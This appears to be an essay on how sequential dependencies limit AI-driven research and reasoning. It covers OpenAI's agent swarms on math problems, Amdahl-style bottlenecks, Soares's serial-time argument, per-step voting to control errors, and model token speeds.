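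The proof in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is only three pages long. It starts from a theorem that two mathematicians proved independently in the 1970s. That theorem lets us label every line with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the labels cancel out wherever lines meet. The proof replaces each label with a pair of strings, chosen so that each string occurs on either two or none of the lines that meet at any point. The lines that carry a particular string then form loops. Since every line carries two strings, the loops together cover every line twice.

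The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks people could have found this proof in the 1980s, and traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper. If so, the problem stayed open for about forty years after the results needed to solve it were available. Bloom suspects that people tried the natural labelling, saw it fail and gave up, while the AI kept trying small variations. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland offers another explanation, that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

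### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, a place where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The successful group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

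OpenAI's researchers gave some groups of agents versions of the problem in which flows always stay smooth, and gave other groups versions in which flows can break down. Agents could send messages within their group. Later, the researchers used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes a researcher who compared this role to a bumble bee carrying information between groups.

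Some of the work happened in stages. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and found a singularity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. This second stage took at most about 38 of the 88 hours. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

Both stages also depended on earlier research by people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method for building a singularity from an infinite series of smooth flows in a 2021 dissertation. By 2023, he and Diego Córdoba had used the method to find a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but it required a force that wasn't smooth, a defect the agents had to remove.

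The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 41 years to write that many, and in 88 hours it could write only about 32 million. A chain of reasoning that passes from agent to agent has the same limit. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens, so they did a lot of work alone between messages. Even in the hour spent on the cycle double cover conjecture, each agent could have written about 360,000 tokens in a row at the same speed.

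The large number of agents may have mattered less than the length of their chains. The success could also be due to a stronger model (OpenAI switched to a newer version partway through), the ideas that researchers carried between groups, or the instruction not to give up. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with, say, 100 agents instead of 10,000, or with agents that can't exchange messages. It has published no such comparison for either proof.

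Other results suggest that a large team isn't always necessary. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI solved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture with a straightforward query to a chatbot. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with several AI models, had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force by August 22, before OpenAI's agents started. But these were different problems, and Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year before. Companies also tend to report only successes, as Bloom points out, so nobody outside them knows how often large teams fail.

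### Waiting for experiments and people

A mathematical idea can be tested by reasoning alone, but most research also requires waiting for experiments. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the experiments as the serial part. Suppose a researcher spends six days planning, programming and analysing, and 25 days waiting for two experiments, the second of which depends on the first. If AI makes the researcher's own work ten times faster, the project takes 25.6 days instead of 31.

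Training an AI model is a long sequence of steps, because each update to its parameters starts from the result of the last. Using more examples per update can reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond some point adding more examples hardly helps.

More computing power can shorten a project if its experiments don't depend on one another's results. If they do, a laboratory can sometimes still save time by running the follow-up experiments for every possible outcome in advance, but this takes more work. For a design with ten yes-or-no choices, testing all 1,024 combinations at once takes about a hundred times as many experiments as making the choices one after another.

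OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes several such dependencies in the company's work. Researchers design an improvement, write tests, build the software to try it at scale, look for errors during training, and add successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

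Agents often have to wait for people too. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents have also removed some waits. Fewer researchers now bring technical problems to other teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them.

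A company can keep its machines busy while an important project is delayed. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of processors used for reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

OpenAI's November report shows that the agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running trained models). If a project needs one such check and one such programming task, and the results are independent, agents would finish both without help about 20% of the time.

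The evaluation organisation METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, according to a summary of its November findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

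Forecasters use simple formulas to estimate how much experiments hold researchers back. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes

speed of software progress = (speed of researchers)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

where every quantity is relative to its starting value. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, software improves about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would require researchers to work 5.3 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for either.

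By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the computing power for experiments would lower the speed-up required of researchers from 5.3 to about 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as its researchers got faster. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, while METR puts it at 80%.

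Greenblatt's formula implies that fast enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. This can't be true if each new idea depends on the result of a month-long experiment, since even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait for the result. Greenblatt expects the formula to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

### Adding more researchers

Making researchers ten times as fast is different from hiring ten times as many. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings imply roughly a tenfold speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

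Economists often describe the loss from adding researchers with an exponent, λ (lambda):

research output per year ∝ L<sup>λ</sup>

L is the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling L doubles the output. If λ is less than 1, doubling it less than doubles the output because researchers get in one another's way, which economists call *stepping on toes*. The table shows the factor by which output grows.

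| Researchers | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 times as many | 10 | 25 | 63 |
| 10,000 times as many | 100 | 631 | 3,981 |

Matching the output of researchers who are ten times as fast takes about 27 times as many people if λ is 0.7, and 100 times as many if λ is 0.5. Cotra's claim is stronger, because it implies that beyond some number of people, adding more doesn't increase output.

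Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, which economists describe with a second exponent, β. When the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, economists can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from the data. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated β at about 3.1 for the US economy. If λ were 0.5, a β of about 1.55 would fit the same trend. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used a λ of 0.7, a judgement informed by economic research rather than a direct measurement. Greenblatt's 0.55 measures the effect of making researchers faster, not λ.

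Duplicated work can make λ less than 1 even when no step has to wait for another. Suppose each researcher tests one of 100 equally promising ideas, chosen at random. Ten researchers will test about 9.6 different ideas on average, and 100 will test about 63. Ten times as many researchers therefore produce 6.6 times as many results, which corresponds to a λ of 0.82. A coordinator who assigns each researcher a different idea can eliminate this loss.

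Dependent steps can also reduce λ, but a coordinator can't remove their effect. Consider a project with 1,000 days of work, in which the longest chain of dependent steps takes 100 days. By Brent's bound, ten people can finish it in 100 to 200 days, and a hundred people in 100 to 110. Going from one person to ten makes the project at least five times as fast, so λ is at least 0.7. Going from ten to a hundred at most halves the time, so λ is at most 0.3. From a hundred to a thousand, λ is at most 0.04.

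An estimate from small teams may therefore be far too optimistic for very large ones. If λ stayed at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would finish a ten-year project in under six hours, even if the project included a year-long experiment.

Estimates based on human research could also be too pessimistic for AI agents because agents may duplicate less work. The register of approaches in the cycle double cover prompt is one way to reduce duplication, although coordination also takes effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how limits on parallel research affect growth after AI automates research. If the limits have no effect, growth can accelerate explosively. Weaker limits slow this explosion, and stricter ones prevent it. But automation may also help in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. For example, AI systems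 might quickly get better at judging which ideas to pursue. According to the essay, developers could also design them to think in more varied ways than people do.

### Soares's argument about serial time

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that *alignment* research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may need a long time that adding researchers can't shorten. He was responding to researchers who accept that their work speeds up AI in general but consider it worthwhile because it helps alignment more.

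Soares gives a simplified example in which aligning *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years. People working in parallel could finish 900 of these in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that can be worked on at the same time, but each takes 25 years because its steps must happen in order. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible because only 24 years remain, even if that research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

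In this example, 1,000 person-years of work are spread over at least 25 years, so on average at most 40 people can be working at once. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but Soares chose them as an illustration and says the real situation is more complex. The argument depends on whether alignment research contains such long chains of sequential work.

Soares's main evidence comes from the history of science. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes two of the examples, Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares thinks such work requires one researcher to concentrate on a problem for years, while larger groups can help with implementation and small improvements. The discussion includes the question of whether people could divide even this kind of work.

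Einstein had the first main idea of general relativity in 1907 and the final equations in 1915, but not all of those eight years were necessary. In 1912 he considered equations close to the right ones and rejected them, then spent more than two years on a theory that turned out to be wrong. A colleague who pursued the rejected equations at the same time might have shortened the search. As with the cycle double cover conjecture, the total time is only an upper limit on the time needed for the steps that had to happen in sequence.

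Soares also observes that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Four times as many skilled people don't finish the work in a quarter of the time, because each new person with a strong vision tends to start in a new direction. One reader replied that alignment isn't unusual in this respect, since hardly any large human project speeds up in proportion to its staff. Separate directions may also be useful if nobody knows which will work. They are evidence of an unavoidable sequence only if success requires one direction to build on another's results.

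In a reply to Soares's note, one writer questions whether all the years before AGI matter equally. He or she puts more weight on the period that starts when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI and ends when strong superintelligence arrives. On this view, lengthening this period is more valuable than delaying its start. If the most important alignment experiments require systems close to AGI, researchers can't start them until those systems exist.

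## What sequential limits imply about many weaker minds

The limits on parallel computation suggest an argument that a large group of weaker minds can't replace one stronger mind:

1. Some valuable inferences need a long chain of dependent steps, even by the best method.
2. Adding minds to a group lets it take more steps at once but doesn't shorten the chain.
3. Therefore, a group of weaker minds can't match one stronger mind by any deadline that matters.

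The first premise is plausible, but nobody has proved it for real intellectual work. The second is true of a fixed method, though a larger group may be able to use another method with a shorter chain of steps. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about how fast a mind takes steps, not how clever it is.

Suppose a task due tomorrow takes a million steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A mind that takes 100 steps a second finishes in under three hours. A mind that takes one step a second needs 11.6 days, and so does a group of a million such minds, because they can't work on different steps at the same time. The group misses the deadline because its members are slow. If they took 100 steps a second, any one of them could finish in time without being any smarter.

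### Speed without cleverness

A long chain of steps may require very little cleverness. An ordinary desktop processor did the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's time-lock puzzle. No number of mathematicians could have done them by hand, and a genius could have helped only by factoring the modulus. In Bostrom's terms, a long chain favours a speed superintelligence over a quality superintelligence.

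A slow group can also finish a long chain if the deadline is far enough away. Suppose each worker takes one step per second and hands over to someone new after 10,000 steps, and each handover takes ten minutes. A million steps then take about 12.3 days, instead of 11.6 without handovers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses speed as "serial causal depth" and describes time as a resource that allows events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also points out that Intel doesn't hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that its most valuable discoveries depend on earlier ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made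 elsewhere, as Carl Shulman suggested to him.

But Yudkowsky expects better methods of thinking to be a bigger advantage for machines than speed. He writes that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

### Errors along the chain

A cleverer mind may make fewer mistakes, which lets it follow longer chains. If each step is right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result, t steps succeed with probability p<sup>t</sup>, which gives the 37% mentioned earlier for 1,000 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which the chance of success falls to s:

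length = ln s / ln p

A reasoner that is 99.9% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps without error, while one that is 99.99% accurate has an even chance of completing 6,931. This improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times as long.

A group can achieve the same improvement by voting on every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, collect answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, then

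chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup> times that of the first.

The table applies this formula to a chain of 1,000 steps.

| Accuracy on one step | Chance that one reasoner completes the chain | Lead needed for a 99% chance | Average votes per step |
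|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.004% | 3 | 3.1 |
| 90% | less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup> | 6 | 7.5 |
| 60% | less than 1 in 10<sup>221</sup> | 29 | 145 |

On these assumptions, reasoners who get four steps in ten wrong can together follow a chain that none could follow alone. They can vote on a step at the same time, but they must settle each step before starting the next. The group can become as reliable as one flawless reasoner of the same speed, but no faster.

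Voting only on the finished result is much less efficient than voting at every step. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one 1,000-step chain in 23,000 is free of errors, so a group would need about 23 million steps to produce one correct chain, compared with about 3,100 if it voted at every step. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on final answers only slightly increased the number of steps a model could carry out.

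Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at every step on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. Each copy wrote the next move and the new position. The researchers accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted because these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

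The Towers of Hanoi isn't inherently sequential, however. The number of zeros at the end of a move's number in binary determines which disk moves. Twelve is 1100, which ends in two zeros, so the twelfth move uses the third-smallest disk. A similar rule gives the pegs, so a million workers could each work out one move at the same time. The experiment shows that voting can control errors over a million steps, but the researchers had supplied the strategy and the division into steps.

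Voting also fails if the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy fails on the same one step in 10,000. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then at most about 90%, however many copies vote, and the chance of completing a million is practically zero. In two runs on the same 10,000 random steps of the puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. Shared mistakes are probably much more common in research, where copies of a model may all have the same misconception.

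### Do errors become more likely as a task goes on?

The calculations so far assume that every step is equally reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word at a time and asking for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns led models to make more mistakes later, though not Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Workers can compute running totals in parallel, so these failures are due to unreliability, not a need for depth.

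The evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Tasks on which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that failures become less likely as a task proceeds.

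Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such data can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents could fail at a constant or even rising rate within every task and still produce the same curve. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause.

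Groups have an advantage because a worker who sees only one step may do it more reliably than someone in the middle of a long task. But the advantage holds only if a short note can convey everything the step depends on.

### Holding more in mind

A position in the 20-disk puzzle takes about 32 bits, so it is easy to pass on. But a mathematician who partly understands a problem may have dozens of related ideas in mind, including some they can't yet put into words. A mind that can hold all of these at once can take steps that workers who each receive a page of notes can't.

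Yudkowsky uses a chess game to illustrate the limits of sharing thoughts in words. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. A team member who had analysed a position carefully couldn't copy that state of mind to a hundred others and have each of them explore a variation.

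The game is weak evidence about depth. It lasted four months, or about two days for each pair of moves, so the team had plenty of time. Most of its members were also much weaker players than Kasparov. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and he thinks this weakens the evidence substantially.

He makes a similar distinction about science. He thinks adding scientists has sped up progress remarkably little. One possible reason is that discoveries build on one another, but he thinks problems with scientific institutions are more likely to be the main causes. AI systems that could copy skills from one another might avoid many of these problems. The poor record of large human groups is therefore not good evidence that large groups of AI systems would do as badly.

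In principle, any mind can make up for a lack of understanding by taking more steps. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but uses endless paper tape to simulate a machine that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. His essay estimates, very roughly, that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At one operation a second, one person would need about 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Eight billion people sharing the work would need about two weeks, ignoring the time to exchange results. A crowd of weaker minds could in theory replace a stronger one, but it would be about a million times slower, and nobody knows what instructions to give it.

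### Finding a shorter chain

The most valuable kind of cleverness may be seeing that most of the steps are unnecessary. The person who first used determinants to test for matchings replaced the old chain of steps rather than following it faster or more reliably.

Groups can help find a shortcut because many members can search at the same time. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, at least one of 10,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 46,000 will succeed 99% of the time. The 64 agents that worked on the cycle double cover conjecture searched in roughly this way. But somebody must also recognise the shortcut, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and much harder for a scientific theory that nobody can test yet. Adding more members of the same kind also doesn't help if none of them can form the necessary idea.

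### The hundred-step observation

The brain is the best evidence that a huge number of slow, simple units can do what one unit can't. Neurons typically fire at most 100 or 200 times a second, yet people recognise a face or understand a word in less than a second. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded that such judgements must take at most about 100 sequential steps. Billions of neurons can take part in each step. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the number of sequential steps in intelligent activity "remarkably small" and doubted many theories of the mind that relied on central control and manipulating symbols.

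This observation influenced modern AI. In an interview with David Beyer, Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, gave it as a reason to expect that a large network with 10 or 15 layers could solve vision. He and Alex Krizhevsky then trained such networks and got much better results than anyone else had. But Sutskever said that the sequential part of these systems "gives you the power", and noted that the best vision networks were getting deeper every year.

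The hundred-step limit applies only to quick judgements. At 100 steps a second, a person can take nearly three million steps in an eight-hour day, and people rely on long sequences of thoughts when they do long division or plan a proof. The connections that make quick judgements possible also took years of learning to form, so an expert's fast, shallow judgement can depend on a very long chain of earlier steps.

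A crowd of people is also much less connected than a brain. A neuron can pass a signal to thousands of others within milliseconds, while people exchange a few words a second. The brain shows that very weak units can produce intelligence if they are connected in the right way, but it doesn't show that people or AI agents can do the same by sending one another messages.

### Is intelligence mostly a parallel problem?

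In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that the brain is wasteful because it can perform only 100 operations in sequence each second. A machine that performs 1,000 operations one after another can imitate one that performs 1,000 at once, but the reverse isn't true in general. He considers it obvious that a skilled designer could therefore build general intelligence with fewer total operations if a billion of them could happen in sequence each second.

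The first half of his comparison is indeed obvious. The second half is close to the unproved claim that NC and P differ, and it doesn't show that general intelligence benefits from long chains.

Chess offers some support. Yudkowsky notes in a 2013 essay that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov with 2.8 billion operations a second, several million times fewer than Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain. But programmers designed Rybka only to play chess, which Kasparov's brain hadn't evolved to do. Yudkowsky also marvels that Kasparov could compete with the earlier computer Deep Blue while considering only about two moves a second.

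Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He calls serial programming "a convenient myth" that makes programmers' work easier, and argues that physics allows only parallel computation to be efficient. In one clock cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can carry out either a single step of an ordinary program or many thousands of small multiplications. He adds that the AI systems then making the most progress were wide, shallow networks inspired by the brain.

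Cannell is right about cost, but doing more multiplications per cycle doesn't help with a step that has to wait for an earlier result. His description of AI systems also fits a single pass through a model better than it fits the reasoning models that came later. Written reasoning has produced large gains in mathematics and much smaller gains on tests of knowledge, which suggests that long chains of reasoning are valuable for some tasks and that parallel computation is enough for others.

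### How fast one AI can think

Processor clock rates have only about doubled since they reached 3 gigahertz in the early 2000s, but designers can still reduce the time a model takes to write each token.

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports speeds on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) and *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) give figures for smaller models. The table compares these figures with a person speaking 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens a second.

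| Model and service, August to October 2026 | Tokens per second in one stream | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | about 70 | 20 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 1,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 1,300 |

A single large model can thus produce words tens or hundreds of times as fast as a person. Its advantage in thinking speed may be smaller or larger, because people don't put every thought into words. A model may need ten times as many words to reach the same conclusion, which would reduce a 225-fold advantage to about 22-fold.

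Data centres produce far more tokens in total than any one stream can. *intelligence explosion* (2025) estimates that 16 Nvidia H200 chips running Llama 3 405B can together write about 2,600 tokens a second, before a correction factor. At that rate, 100,000 chips would write about 16.5 million tokens a second, enough for some 236,000 streams at 70 tokens a second each.

The reason is mostly the time needed to move data. To write one token, the chips must read all of this model's parameters from memory, about 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H200s can read about 77,000 gigabytes a second, so one stream can't exceed about 190 tokens a second without further tricks. But once the chips have read a parameter, they can use it for many streams, so extra streams add little time. Cerebras reduces the delay by keeping parameters on a chip the size of a silicon wafer.

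Faster memory can't remove the sequential steps within each pass. The largest Gemma 3 model needs at most 11,662 of them per token, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count. If each step took a nanosecond, or about three clock cycles, a token would take 12 microseconds, and the model would produce about 86,000 tokens a second. That is about 20 times the fastest speed in the table. The practical limit is lower because signals also need time to travel between parts of a chip. Using shallower models, or guessing several tokens and checking them together, could raise that limit.

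Fast serial hardware would matter even more if training came to require many small updates in strict sequence, a possibility that *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* considers but gives less than a 25% chance. If a company with special chips could complete such a training run in six months, a competitor whose chips took 50 times as long per update would need 25 years, no matter how many chips it bought.

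Outside the model, faster thinking helps only until something else becomes the slowest step. Nakamura describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, found a one-line fix for a graphics driver with AI help, after 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts. If each restart took five minutes, the restarts alone would take an hour and a half, however fast the model generated tokens. Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell which kind of delay dominates in a field. A laboratory that closes at night is probably limited by how fast its researchers think, while astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time because their work is limited by access to the telescope.

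The speeds in the table also contradict an assumption of the argument about weaker minds. Smaller models are usually less capable, but they write faster because each token requires less computation and less data. At the speeds shown, Gemma 4 31B can take about 4.6 times as many sequential steps as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same time. If Sol still solves a problem first, it must need fewer steps, make fewer mistakes or do more in each step.
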